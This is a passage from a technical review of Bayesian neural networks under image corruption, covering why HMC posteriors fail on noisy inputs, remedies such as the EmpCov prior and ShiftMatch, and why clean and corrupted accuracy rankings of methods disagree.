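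In a long enough run, the particle visits each region in proportion to its posterior probability. Each sample for the ResNet-20 took 70,248 small steps and about an hour on 512 of Google's TPU processors. Three separate runs, or chains, produced 720 networks, using as much computation as 60 million ordinary passes through the training set.

The chains agreed well on most predictions, but the distributions of some weights clearly differed between chains, so no chain had explored the whole posterior.

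| Method | Clean accuracy (%) | Corrupted accuracy (%) | Same prediction as HMC on corrupted images (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | **89.6** | 70.9 | 86.0 (between chains) |
| Single network | 83.4 | 71.0 | 72.0 |
| Deep ensemble of 50 | 88.5 | 77.0 | 79.3 |
| Independent normal on every weight | 86.5 | 75.4 | 75.5 |
| SGLD | 89.3 | **78.8** | 78.0 |
| cSG-HMC | **89.6** | 76.4 | **80.9** |

SGLD is a sampler that needs less compute. It adds noise to ordinary mini-batch training and skips the accept-or-reject step. All the methods were trained on 40,960 images without data augmentation, which partly explains the single network's low accuracy on clean images.

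Averaged over all corruptions and severities, HMC and the single network are about equally accurate, so the 25-point gap on pixelation is an extreme case. HMC still loses much more accuracy relative to clean images, 18.7 points against 12.4 for the single network. The samplers that need less compute match HMC on clean images and clearly beat it on corrupted ones. Izmailov and colleagues therefore suggest that when approximate Bayesian methods improve accuracy under corruption, this may be a sign that they approximate the posterior poorly.

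The sampled posterior was nevertheless good at recognising unfamiliar images. It separated house numbers from CIFAR-10 images with a detection score of 0.88, compared with 0.85 for the ensemble.

### Which corruptions do the damage

A follow-up study, *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*, repeated the comparison with smaller networks. On MNIST-C, Izmailov and colleagues found that HMC networks did comparatively well on shears, rotations, translations and changes of scale, but badly on noise, fog and brighter backgrounds. On fog and brighter backgrounds, a convolutional HMC network with one of the priors fell to the level of random guessing, while a deep ensemble stayed above 90% accuracy. On CIFAR-10-C, HMC scored below even the MAP solution on all four kinds of noise.

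Drawing more samples made little difference. On brightened digits, a fully connected network was 22.3% accurate with 100 samples and 23.4% accurate with 1,200.

### A weight that the training data never affect

The corner pixels of MNIST images are black in every training image, so their value is always zero. The weights from such a "dead" pixel are always multiplied by zero and cannot change any training prediction. If w is one of these weights and its prior is independent of the other weights, the posterior splits into two parts:

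$$p(w, w_{\text{rest}} \mid D) = p(w)\; p(w_{\text{rest}} \mid D)$$

Training therefore leaves the posterior over w equal to its prior. Each sampled network has a random value for w, which is harmless until a corruption makes the pixel bright. The MAP solution instead sets w to the peak of its prior, which is normally zero, so the pixel has no effect.

To see the effect of one such weight, add a third pixel to the cat-and-dog classifier and suppose that it is black in all training images. It feeds a hidden unit that computes ReLU(wx₃ − 0.2), and three times the unit's output is added to the score for "dog". On the clean image x₃ is 0, the unit is off, and the scores are 1.7 and 1.2 as before, which gives "cat" 62%. Now let noise raise x₃ to 1. With a standard normal prior on w, the results are:

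| Value of w | Output of the hidden unit | Score for "dog" | Probability of "cat" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (MAP solution) | 0 | 1.2 | 62% |
| −1 | 0 | 1.2 | 62% |
| 0.5 | 0.3 | 2.1 | 40% |
| 1 | 0.8 | 3.6 | 13% |
| Average over the posterior | 0.31 | – | **46%** |

The MAP solution is still right, but the Bayesian average now predicts "dog". The ReLU prevents the random values from cancelling, because a positive draw can switch the unit on while a negative one leaves it off. If the pixel fed directly into the two scores, averaging would bring the prediction closer to 50% but could not change the predicted class. The follow-up study likewise shows that in Bayesian linear regression, the average prediction equals the MAP prediction even for shifted inputs.

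### Directions in which the training images never vary

Dead pixels are a special case. Suppose every training input satisfies the same linear equation,

$$\sum_j c_j x_j = c_0$$

for some fixed numbers c. Izmailov and colleagues prove that the corresponding combination of first-layer weights and bias also keeps its prior distribution, provided that the weights and biases have independent normal priors with the same variance. The MAP solution sets this combination to zero.

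For example, two neighbouring pixels may be equal in every training image. The weight pairs (3, 1) and (2, 2) then give identical outputs on those images, so the posterior contains both. The penalty on squared weights favours (2, 2). If noise changes the pixels from (0.5, 0.5) to (0.9, 0.1), the output with (3, 1) rises from 2.0 to 2.8, while the output with (2, 2) stays at 2.0.

In a convolutional layer, the same argument applies to small patches of the image. The kernel uses each of its weights at every position, so the problem comes from linear relations that hold in every patch, not from pixels that are black only in one corner. Translating an image moves its patches without changing most of them, which is consistent with the good results on translations. Random noise breaks nearly all of these relations.

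The most direct evidence comes from a fully connected network on MNIST. Izmailov and colleagues found the principal components of the training images, which are directions ordered by how much the images vary along them. In the sampled networks, first-layer weights along the low-variance directions followed the prior almost exactly. Noise along the 50 lowest-variance directions badly hurt the Bayesian network but hardly affected the MAP solution. The two were similarly robust to noise along the 50 highest-variance directions.

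Very small training sets have a similar effect, since more directions are constant by chance. With 50 training digits, HMC reached 53.4% accuracy on ordinary test digits and the MAP solution reached 66.4%. With 1,000, both reached about 90%.

The explanation is less complete for CIFAR-10. Photographs rarely have dead pixels, so the affected directions must be only nearly constant, such as fine checkerboard patterns. Pixelation creates abrupt edges between blocks and probably adds variation in these directions, but nobody has shown that this accounts for the 25-point loss.

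### Why most approximations escape

A deep ensemble averages several approximate MAP solutions, none of which is sensitive to the constant directions. SWAG fits its normal distribution to weights from late in training, when weight decay has already brought the unused weight combinations close to zero, so their fitted spread is small too. Monte Carlo dropout also starts from an approximate MAP solution, and removing units doesn't usually make the network sensitive to those directions.

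Variational inference avoids this problem only if its distributions are simple enough. In the two-pixel example, suppose the posterior has a standard deviation of 0.1 along the sum of the weights, which the data fix closely, and 1 along their difference. Independent normal distributions cannot be narrow in one diagonal direction and wide in the other, so the best fit has a standard deviation of 0.14 for each weight and therefore also along the difference. This misrepresents the posterior but makes the network more robust. A normal distribution with a full covariance matrix would match the posterior's spread and be just as vulnerable to corrupted inputs. Independent distributions don't help with a dead pixel either, because each of its weights can match its prior exactly.

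The follow-up study reports these accuracies (%) for the fully connected network on MNIST:

| Test images | MAP | Independent normals | HMC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | **98.5** | 97.9 | 98.2 |
| Gaussian noise | **70.6** | 62.5 | 43.2 |
| Motion blur | **86.7** | 82.2 | 82.1 |
| Brightness | 50.6 | **68.9** | 22.3 |
| Stripe | 34.1 | **47.7** | 34.8 |

Independent normals do much better than HMC on noise and brightness, as expected from the argument, and about the same on motion blur. In the ResNet-20 comparison, they also do better than the single network on corrupted images. Constant directions are therefore unlikely to be the main reason the same kind of posterior did worse than a single network in 2020. The training difficulties that Dusenberry and colleagues suspected are a more likely explanation.

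### Whether uncertain factors have the same fault

Trinh and colleagues state briefly that node-based networks avoid this problem because their weights remain point estimates. The derivation below, which is not from their paper, supports this for dead inputs but shows that other constant directions are an exception.

The input factor on a dead pixel also has no effect on the training predictions, so it keeps its prior, with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.1. But it multiplies a weight that the data don't affect and that the L2 penalty drives towards zero. The effective weight is therefore 0 × s₃ = 0 for every draw, and "cat" stays at 62% in the example above. The same would be true even for an extreme draw from a Cauchy distribution.

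The protection weakens if the weight has not decayed. Each step of AdamW, a common optimiser, multiplies such a weight by 1 minus the learning rate times the weight decay. With a learning rate of 0.001, weight decay of 0.01 and 78,000 steps (200 epochs on CIFAR-10 in batches of 128), the weight keeps 46% of its initial value. If a weight of 0.5 is left in the example, "cat" falls to 40% even without noise on the factor. Noise on the factor then adds a standard deviation of only 0.05 to the effective weight, so the leftover weight causes most of the harm. Small initial weights reduce the risk. Izmailov and colleagues found that, with standard initial values, ordinary training without weight decay stayed competitive under corruption, and that larger initial weights made most corruptions more harmful.

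A nearly constant pixel can also cause errors on corrupted images, because training may keep its weight if the pixel's small variations help classify the images. Suppose the third pixel is 0.01 in pictures of dogs and 0 in pictures of cats, and training gives it a weight of 5. The pixel then contributes only 0.05 on clean images of dogs, but 2.5 if noise raises it to 0.5. The MAP solution has the same problem, and a factor with a standard deviation of 0.1 adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.25 to the contribution of 2.5.

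The exception concerns constant directions that combine several inputs. Take the two equal pixels again, with fitted weights (2, 2):

- **An output factor** changes them to (2r, 2r). Their difference stays zero for every r, so the unit still ignores any difference between the pixels.
- **Input factors** change them to (2s₁, 2s₂). The training images constrain only the sum of s₁ and s₂, so under exact inference their difference keeps its prior distribution. The difference between the effective weights then has a standard deviation of 0.28.

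Under a full posterior with a standard normal prior on each weight, that standard deviation would be 1.41, five times as large. Input factors therefore reintroduce a small part of the fault, and output factors on the same layer none of it.

This difference is probably minor for photographs. A convolutional layer has only one input factor per channel, so these factors preserve relations between neighbouring pixels of the same colour and can disturb only relations between channels, such as red, green and blue being equal in grey images. In deeper layers, output factors have no clear advantage, because one layer's output factor acts much like the next layer's input factor.

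One could check this by testing two fully connected networks, one with input factors only and one with output factors only, on MNIST images with noise added along the dataset's low-variance directions, as in the follow-up study. If the derivation is right, the output-only network should be about as robust as the MAP solution, and the input-only network slightly less robust.

Having few uncertain parameters is not enough for this protection. The low-rank networks of Toure and Stephens put a distribution on every entry of A and B in W = ABᵀ. The row of B for a dead pixel keeps its prior, and A passes the random values on to the hidden units. By this argument, these networks should also do worse on corrupted inputs, as the full posterior does, even though they have far fewer parameters than rank-1 networks.

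### Colder posteriors and heavier tails

A cold posterior raises the posterior density to the power 1/T, with a temperature T below 1. Along a constant direction, this multiplies the standard deviation of the weights by the square root of T. At T = 0.01, the weight w in the example would have a standard deviation of 0.1, and only 2% of draws would switch the hidden unit on. The hot posteriors that help node-based networks use a T above 1, but they widen only the distribution of the factors.

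The sampling study found that a very cold posterior did as well as ordinary training on noisy digits, and its researchers expected the same on CIFAR-10-C. In the follow-up, setting T = 0.01 improved CIFAR-10-C results on noise but gave only a marginal gain overall. On MNIST-C, cooling worsened results on brightness and stripes.

Weight priors with heavier tails did not solve the problem either. Izmailov and colleagues tried Laplace and Student-t priors, among others. Student-t priors matched or beat the MAP solution on all the geometric changes, but every prior did poorly on Gaussian noise, brightness and fog. Weights that the data do not constrain are still drawn at random from the prior, whatever its shape. This does not apply to heavy-tailed Cauchy factors, because they multiply weights that training has already fitted.

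### Priors that follow the training images

The EmpCov prior, also from the follow-up study, deals with the cause directly. It gives the weights into each first-layer unit a normal prior with covariance

$$\alpha \Sigma + \epsilon I$$

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the training inputs, α sets the overall scale and ε is a small positive number. Directions in which the images vary a lot get a wide prior. Along a constant direction the variance is only ε, so the sampled weights stay close to zero, much like the MAP solution. For a convolutional layer, Σ is the covariance of the patches.

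With EmpCov, HMC roughly matched deep ensembles for a fully connected network on MNIST and a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, improving most on noise. For a convolutional network on MNIST, EmpCov raised accuracy under Gaussian noise from 32.7% to 58.3% but hardly helped with brightness or fog.

Brightness and fog raise the average pixel value by 1.44 and 0.89 standard deviations. Adding a constant c to every pixel adds c times the sum of the kernel's weights to every output of a convolution. If that sum is −0.8, brightness lowers all the outputs by 1.15, and the ReLU may then set the whole channel to zero. A second prior, SumFilter, therefore favours kernels whose weights sum to zero. With it, the convolutional network matched or beat the MAP solution on every MNIST-C corruption except impulse noise and edge detection.

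Each of these priors fixes a particular weakness. EmpCov also assumes that directions with little variation carry little information. That assumption is reasonable for images but wrong for a table in which an important feature has a small scale. It can also reduce accuracy when a misleading feature varies a lot. In one test, ten pixels indicated the class in the training images but not in the test images. EmpCov lowered the fully connected network's accuracy from 90.8% to 87.0%, below the MAP solution's 88.7%. On CIFAR-10 images with altered contrast, HMC with EmpCov was still worse than the MAP solution.

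### Correcting the features at test time

ShiftMatch leaves the posterior unchanged and corrects the features instead. Wang and Aitchison (2022), in *Robustness to Corruption in Pre-trained Bayesian Neural Networks*, collect the features of a batch of corrupted images at each layer and transform them to have the same mean and covariance as the training features:

$$H' = \tilde{H}_{\text{test}}\, C_{\text{test}}^{-1/2}\, C_{\text{train}}^{1/2} + M_{\text{train}}$$

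The tilde marks features with their mean subtracted, the two matrices C are covariances, and M is the training mean. Suppose a single feature has mean 2 and standard deviation 4 in the foggy batch, and mean 1 and standard deviation 2 in training. The transformation then changes a value of 6 to 3. It also removes new variation in directions that were constant during training, before that variation reaches the randomly drawn weights.

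Applied to the training images, the formula changes nothing. The method therefore works on existing networks without retraining, including the costly HMC samples from the 2021 study. The table shows the gain in accuracy on CIFAR-10-C, in percentage points:

| Severity | Single network | Deep ensemble | HMC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.8 | 1.8 | **5.2** |
| 2 | 5.1 | 3.7 | **8.9** |
| 3 | 7.7 | 6.2 | **12.8** |
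| 4 | 10.4 | 9.1 | **18.3** |
| 5 | 13.1 | 12.4 | **24.6** |

HMC gained the most, as expected if shifted features were its particular weakness. Most of the gain came from matching only the mean and variance of each channel, as batch normalisation does when it stays on at test time. This simpler correction raised HMC's accuracy at severity 5 by 21.9 points, and the full method added another 2.7.

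After the correction, HMC and deep ensembles were about equally accurate, so the enormous amount of computation HMC requires brought little benefit. Deep ensembles also still had the best ECE. The correction did poorly on translated digits because changing the covariance cannot undo a translation.

ShiftMatch also needs a batch of images with similar corruptions, which a system that classifies one photograph at a time does not have. The gains were smaller when half the images in a batch were clean. Comparing a network that uses ShiftMatch with one that does not is unfair because only the first uses the corrupted test images as a group. A comparison of factor-based networks should therefore apply ShiftMatch to every method or to none.

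*Quantifying Uncertainty in the Presence of Distribution Shifts* (2025) also uses the test inputs, but through a prior on the weights that depends on both the training inputs and the new input. Predictions can therefore become less certain when the new input looks unusual. The paper approximates the posterior by variational inference.

### Newer samplers and partly stochastic networks

Later work on sampled posteriors gives no simple ranking. *Walking on the Fiber* (2025) trains a network on clean images, then explores the posterior with a sampler that needs less computation. Its log-likelihood was competitive with other methods on digits rotated by up to 30 degrees, but on only some of the 15 CIFAR-10 corruptions. *Understanding the Trade-offs in Accuracy and Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) tested predictions on inputs from regions that the training data did not cover. HMC with ReLU activations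 was the most accurate, but HMC with a different activation function had much higher error in wide networks than variational inference with ReLU. The choice of network can therefore matter as much as the quality of the sampling.

*Bayesian Adaptation Gym* (2026) tested large models that read images and text on medical question answering, with Gaussian noise added to the images. Point estimates stayed confident even under heavy noise, while BLoB, the Laplace approximation and two other Bayesian adapters became much less certain. A Bayesian method should become less certain on noisy images, but this does not imply that more of its answers are correct.

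If a full posterior causes harm through weights that the data do not constrain, making only some weights random could avoid it. This does not seem to reduce performance on ordinary benchmarks. Sharma and colleagues compared partly and fully stochastic networks using four inference methods on eight datasets and found no systematic benefit from making every weight random.

The best choice of which weights to treat as uncertain may depend on the test data. *Utilising Gradient-Based Proposals Within Sequential Monte Carlo Samplers* (2025) cites earlier experiments in which uncertainty in the first layer worked best. But the first layer's weights also act directly on dead pixels and other constant directions in the images, so the best choice on familiar data could be the most fragile under noise.

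Keeping the first layer fixed would remove that exposure, but the same problem can occur in the next layer if its weights are random. A hidden unit that outputs zero for every training image acts as a dead input to that layer, and a corruption can make its output nonzero.

*Active and transfer learning with partially Bayesian neural networks* (2025) describes a procedure that could test this. It trains an ordinary network, then samples only some layers with HMC and holds the rest fixed. The study applied it to molecules and materials and tried several choices of layer. Running the same procedure on CIFAR-10-C, sampling the first layer in one version and the last layer in another, would show whether the first layer is as fragile as predicted.

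## Why clean and corrupted rankings disagree

In the 2020 comparison by Dusenberry and colleagues, the eight methods tested on CIFAR-10 come in roughly the same order on clean and corrupted images. A rank correlation measures how closely two orders agree. It is 1 if they are identical, about 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. These are the ranks by accuracy, with tied methods sharing a rank:

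| Method | Clean rank | Corrupted rank |
|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble, larger | 1 | 2 |
| Cauchy factors | 2 | 1 |
| Gaussian factors | 3.5 | 5 |
| Deep ensemble, equal size | 3.5 | 4 |
| BatchEnsemble | 5 | 3 |
| Single network | 6 | 6 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 7 | 8 |
| Full variational posterior | 8 | 7 |

The correlation between the two columns is 0.87. For the top five methods alone it is 0.56, and a random ordering of five methods would give a correlation at least that high about 18% of the time. On CIFAR-100, the corresponding correlations are 0.89 and 0.61. Clean accuracy therefore separates good methods from poor ones, but it only weakly predicts which of the good ones will do best on corrupted images.

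Four pairs of methods change places:

- The larger ensemble leads Cauchy factors by 0.1 percentage points on clean images and trails them by 2.6 on corrupted ones.
- Gaussian factors lead BatchEnsemble by 0.1 points and trail it by 0.8.
- The equal-size ensemble leads BatchEnsemble by 0.1 points and trails it by 0.3.
- Dropout leads the full variational posterior by 1.2 points and trails it by 2.5.

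Architectures can also rank differently on clean and corrupted images. Hendrycks and Dietterich found that DenseNet-121, whose layers also receive the outputs of earlier layers, has a higher clean error on ImageNet than ResNet-50 (25.6% against 23.9%) but a lower mCE (73.4 against 76.7). Similarly, VGG-19 has a lower clean error than ResNet-18 (27.6% against 30.2%) but a higher mCE (88.9 against 84.7).

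### Clean scores are close together

A test set is only a sample of photographs, and another sample would give a slightly different accuracy. For a network with accuracy p on n images, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

An accuracy of 96% measured on 10,000 images has a standard error of 0.2 percentage points, which gives a 95% interval from about 95.6% to 96.4%. Averaging over ten training runs does not remove this error, because all ten runs use the same test images. The five best methods on CIFAR-10 span 0.4 points on clean images and 3.8 points on corrupted ones.

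CIFAR-10-C has 750,000 images for the 15 test corruption types, but they are not independent because each photograph appears 75 times. At 77% accuracy, the standard error would be 0.05 points if the images were independent, and 0.42 points if a network classified either all 75 versions of each photograph correctly or all of them wrongly. The true standard error is between these two values.

Comparing two methods on the same photographs is more precise than these figures suggest, because an unusually hard sample lowers both scores. Let b be the number of images that only method A gets right and c the number that only method B gets right. The difference in accuracy is (b − c)/n, and its standard error is approximately

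$$\frac{\sqrt{b+c}}{n}$$

If b is 155 and c is 145, method A leads by 0.1 points with a standard error of 0.17. One can test how fragile this lead is by repeatedly drawing 10,000 photographs at random from the test set, with repeats allowed, and recomputing both scores each time. Method B would come out ahead in about 28% of these samples.

In three of the four pairs of methods that swap order on CIFAR-10, the lead on clean images is only 0.1 points, so those methods are better described as tied there. On corrupted images, Cauchy factors lead the larger ensemble by 2.6 points, much more than sampling error can explain. BatchEnsemble's 0.8-point lead over Gaussian factors is less certain, because it disappeared when one trained Gaussian network averaged 25 draws per component instead of one. Dropout and the full variational posterior are the only pair with sizeable gaps on both clean and corrupted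 images, in opposite directions.

The choice of photographs is also unlikely to explain the DenseNet reversal. On ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, the two networks' clean errors differ by 1.7 points, and each has a standard error of about 0.2 points.

### Equally good networks can respond differently to corruption

Even an unlimited number of clean test images would not reveal some differences between networks. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on data like the training set but behave differently on other data.

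In one of their examples, a simple model of an epidemic, infections initially grow at a rate of β − 1/D, where β is the transmission rate and D is how long a person stays infectious. The rate is 0.3 per day both when β = 0.5 per day and D = 5 days and when β = 0.4 and D = 10. Both settings therefore fit early case numbers equally well, but the model predicts that 23% of the population will be infected at the peak with the first setting and 40% with the second. The two equal pixels in the previous section left a network's weights ambiguous in the same way.

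D'Amour and colleagues measured the effect in image classifiers by training 50 ResNet-50 networks that differed only in the random seed, which sets the initial weights and the order of the training images. They also ran fine-tuning 30 times on BiT, a larger network pretrained on 300 million images. The corruptions in the table are at severity 5, and SD is the standard deviation between networks in percentage points.

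| ImageNet images | ResNet-50 accuracy (%) | SD | BiT accuracy (%) | SD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 75.9 | 0.1 | 86.2 | 0.1 |
| Pixelation | 19.7 | 2.4 | 55.5 | 0.8 |
| Contrast | 9.1 | 0.8 | 46.2 | 1.9 |
| Motion blur | 10.0 | 0.7 | 51.5 | 0.8 |
| Brightness | 60.7 | 0.3 | 72.3 | 0.2 |

On pixelated images, the spread between ResNet-50 networks is more than ten times the sampling error. If a study trained each of two methods three times and both had this spread, the difference between their averages would have a standard error of about two points, even if the methods were equally good. Pretraining on far more data raised accuracy but did not remove the spread, which was larger for BiT than for ResNet-50 on the contrast corruption.

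Clean accuracy did not predict which networks would do better under corruption, since every 95% interval for the correlation included zero. But the networks' clean accuracies were nearly identical, and in a permutation test the remaining differences were typical of randomly distributed errors. Differences this small could hardly predict anything, so the result applies only to networks from a single recipe and doesn't rule out a strong relationship across a wider range of networks.

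D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from a direct conflict between clean and shifted performance. In a direct conflict, all networks trained with the same recipe should have similar weaknesses. ResNet-50's results on contrast look mostly like a shared weakness, because the average is very low and the spread is under one point. The choice of seed matters much more on pixelation. Training the same recipe with several seeds and comparing the spread on clean images with that on each corruption will show which case applies.

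Confidence can vary between seeds as well. In a test on retinal photographs, two networks that differed only in their fine-tuning seed had nearly identical calibration on the four types of camera used in training, but clearly different calibration on a fifth. If two methods are each run only once, a difference in their ECE under corruption is therefore weak evidence that one is better calibrated.

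*When Accuracy Is Not Enough* (2026) compares methods for learning from mislabelled images. With heavy label noise on CIFAR-100, several methods had similar accuracy but differed widely in how well they detected images from outside the training classes. Detecting such images is a different task from classifying corrupted ones, but here too clean accuracy didn't reveal the differences between methods.

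### Noise strength can reverse the order

More noise on the factors tends to help on corrupted images beyond the point where it starts to reduce clean accuracy, so a ranking depends on the noise level at which each method is tested. Here are two invented methods at two noise levels:

| Method and noise level | Clean accuracy (%) | Corrupted accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| A, low | **96.5** | 77.0 |
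| A, high | 96.1 | **79.0** |
| B, low | 96.4 | 76.0 |
| B, high | 96.0 | 78.0 |

If a study tests A at low noise and B at high noise, A will be better on clean images and B on corrupted ones. At equal noise, A is better on both.

To check for this, one can train each method at several noise levels and plot corrupted accuracy against clean accuracy, with one curve per method. If one curve lies above the other throughout, the apparent reversal came from the choice of noise level. If the curves cross, the better method depends on how much clean accuracy one is willing to lose.

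### The order depends on the score and the average

Most of the swaps on CIFAR-10 disappear when NLL replaces accuracy as the ranking metric. Gaussian factors and the equal-size ensemble then beat BatchEnsemble on both clean and corrupted images, and dropout beats the full variational posterior on both. Cauchy factors still overtake the larger ensemble under corruption, and the one new swap is that they also overtake the equal-size ensemble. Cauchy factors have the best corrupted accuracy and NLL but rank only fourth on corrupted ECE, where Gaussian factors rank first.

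Accuracy and NLL often rank models similarly on familiar data but differently under a shift. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) gives an example using perplexity, the exponential of the average NLL, measured at many points during one model's training. On familiar data, perplexity fell as the model's F1 score (a measure of correct classification) rose, with a correlation of −0.94. On shifted data, the version with the best accuracy had one of the worst perplexities because the model had grown more confident.

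An average also may not show which corruptions account for a difference between two networks. ResNet-18 has a lower corruption error than VGG-19 on 13 of the 15 ImageNet-C types, while VGG-19 is better on fog and brightness. About a third of the gap in mCE comes from pixelation, where the corruption error is 80 for ResNet-18 and 102 for VGG-19. VGG-19 could be the better choice for an application where fog is common and pixelation is rare.

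The choice of corruption types can move a method from first place to last. Laugros and colleagues compared an ordinary ResNet-50 with four robust versions. DeepAugment, a data augmentation method, had the lowest mean corruption error on both the overlapping ImageNet-C types and the others. On the plain border and plain square corruptions, which ImageNet-C does not cover, its errors of 60 and 72 were the highest of the five.

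Saved predictions make it easy to recompute the ranking with each score, at each severity, and with each corruption type left out in turn. If leaving out one type changes which method ranks first, the result depends mainly on that type.

### Tuning can favour one method

The data used to choose settings also affect the ranking. Tuning on clean images tends to select too little noise for heavy corruption, which puts methods that rely on noise at a disadvantage. The problem is worse when clean and shifted performance move in opposite directions. Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, found such cases on several datasets and pointed out that choosing models by clean performance then misses those that perform best on shifted data.

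Tuning on the test corruptions causes the opposite problem. Suppose all settings of a method are equally good, but the measured corrupted accuracy varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. The best of three settings will appear about 0.4 points better than it is, and the best of 20 about 0.9 points. A method with more settings to tune can therefore gain half a point without being better. Retraining the chosen setting with new seeds and reporting only the new runs removes the advantage from lucky runs, but not the advantage from fitting the settings to the test corruptions.

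Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, studied how much model selection matters for methods that aim to predict well on new kinds of data. They compared nine algorithms on seven datasets, using three ways of selecting models. Carefully implemented ordinary training matched the state of the art on all seven, although many of the other algorithms were designed for this problem. They conclude that a method is incomplete unless it includes a way to choose its settings.

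Pretraining can give a method similar help. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) notes that the usual definition of domain generalization requires unseen test data but does not mention pretrained weights. If only one of two methods uses pretrained weights, part of any lead it has may come from the pretraining images.

### When clean accuracy predicts corrupted accuracy

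Across a wide range of models, clean accuracy can closely predict accuracy on shifted data. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour classifiers to modern convolutional networks, and plotted each model's accuracy on shifted data against its clean accuracy. They used a probit scale, which stretches the axis near 0% and 100% so that a small gain near the top counts for more. On many shifts, the points lay almost exactly on a straight line.

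| Test images for CIFAR-10 models | R² |
|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.2 (new photographs of the same classes) | 0.997 |
| Fog | 0.990 |
| Brightness | 0.940 |
| Gaussian noise with the covariance of CIFAR-10 images | 0.93 |
| Ordinary Gaussian noise | 0.44 |

Snow, frost, defocus blur and elastic transformation also gave close fits, but several other corruption types in CIFAR-10-C had no linear trend. Each corruption type followed a line more closely on ImageNet-C than on CIFAR-10-C, and Miller and colleagues do not know why. For fog, changing the network's size, regularisation, training time or amount of training data moved models along the line but rarely off it.

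The best methods can change places even when a line fits clean and corrupted accuracy closely over a wide range. If the models' accuracies on a corruption have a standard deviation of 0.6 on the probit scale and R² is 0.99, the typical distance from the line is 0.06, or 1.8 percentage points at 77% accuracy. The clean accuracies of the five best CIFAR-10 methods span only 0.05 on the probit scale, so a line with slope 1 predicts a difference of about 1.5 points between the best and the worst of them, slightly less than the typical distance from the line.

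Miller and colleagues partly explain why clean and corrupted accuracy follow a line for some corruptions but not others. They consider two classes whose features vary equally in every direction. If a shift multiplies the difference between the class averages by α and the spread by γ, then on the probit scale every linear classifier's accuracy on the shifted data is α/γ times its clean accuracy, so all the classifiers lie on one line. When there are many features, an additional shift in a random direction moves them only slightly off that line.

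Ordinary Gaussian noise breaks this pattern if the features have very different spreads. Suppose the first feature averages +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, with a standard deviation of 1, and the second averages +0.1 and −0.1, with a standard deviation of 0.1. The two features are equally informative. The best classifier uses both and gives the second ten times the weight of the first. The table compares this classifier with one that uses only the first feature. "Equal noise" adds a variance of 0.25 to each feature, and "matched noise" adds a quarter of each feature's variance.

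| Classifier | Clean accuracy | Equal noise | Matched noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both features | **92%** | 65% | **90%** |
| First feature only | 84% | **81%** | 81% |

Equal noise in both features overwhelms the second one, whose large weight passes the noise on to the prediction, so the ranking reverses, whereas matched noise leaves it unchanged. This fits the CIFAR-10 results, where matching the noise covariance to that of the images raised R² from 0.44 to 0.93. The reversal also resembles the failure of sampled posteriors on noisy images, which likewise came from directions in which the training images hardly vary. The model does not explain why the results for fog follow a line so closely.

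A more extreme exception was Camelyon17, a set of tissue images from several hospitals. Models with 95% accuracy on familiar hospitals had between about 50% and 95% accuracy on a new one. The R² between the two accuracies was 0.40, and averaging ten runs of each model did not raise it. Stopping training when accuracy on familiar hospitals was highest raised it to 0.77, so the strength of the relationship depends partly on how researchers select their models.

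The Camelyon17 images also come from a small number of tissue slides, so many are alike. Miller and colleagues tested whether this similarity could affect the linear fit by building 10,000-image test sets from altered copies of CIFAR photographs. The fit was poor with only one or two originals per class and much better with hundreds. The number of different photographs in a corrupted test set also matters more than the total number of images.

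Pretraining sometimes moves models off the line. Networks trained on ImageNet and applied to CIFAR-10 without further training did better on the new photographs than their accuracy on the original test set predicted. After fine-tuning on CIFAR-10, such networks returned to the usual line. But on photographs from wildlife cameras, fine-tuned networks followed a different line from networks trained from scratch, so one line may not be a fair baseline for both.

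### Accuracy beyond what the line predicts

Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, use the line to separate robustness from general accuracy. Let β(x) be the shifted accuracy that ordinary networks with clean accuracy x achieve. The effective robustness of a network f is

$$\rho(f) = \mathrm{acc}_{\text{shifted}}(f) - \beta\big(\mathrm{acc}_{\text{clean}}(f)\big)$$

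Properly estimating β takes many ordinary networks, and the 2020 comparison includes only one. For a rough illustration, draw a line with slope 1 on the probit scale through that single network:

| Method | Predicted corrupted accuracy (%) | Actual (%) | Effective robustness (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cauchy factors | 78.0 | 80.5 | **+2.5** |
| BatchEnsemble | 76.8 | 77.5 | +0.7 |
| Deep ensemble, equal size | 77.2 | 77.2 | 0.0 |
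| Deep ensemble, larger | 78.3 | 77.9 | −0.4 |
| Full variational posterior | 71.7 | 71.3 | −0.4 |
| Gaussian factors | 77.2 | 76.7 | −0.5 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 75.7 | 68.8 | −6.9 |

With any slope between 0.7 and 1.3, Cauchy factors stay at least two points above the line and dropout stays almost seven points below it. The other methods are too close to the line for such a rough estimate to separate them. The full variational posterior's accuracy on corrupted images is about as poor as its clean accuracy predicts. It therefore swaps places with dropout mainly because dropout's accuracy drops unusually far under corruption.

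A method can gain effective robustness by losing clean accuracy, so high effective robustness alone does not make it useful. Taori and colleagues therefore also report relative robustness, the change in shifted accuracy compared with the same network without the method. In one test on video frames, adversarially trained networks had an average effective robustness of +6.7 points, but the ResNet-50 versions had an average relative robustness of −8.5 points. They lost less accuracy than expected between the two test sets but were still less accurate on the shifted one than ordinary networks. Cauchy factors have a relative robustness of +4.4 points on CIFAR-10-C, so they are positive on both measures.

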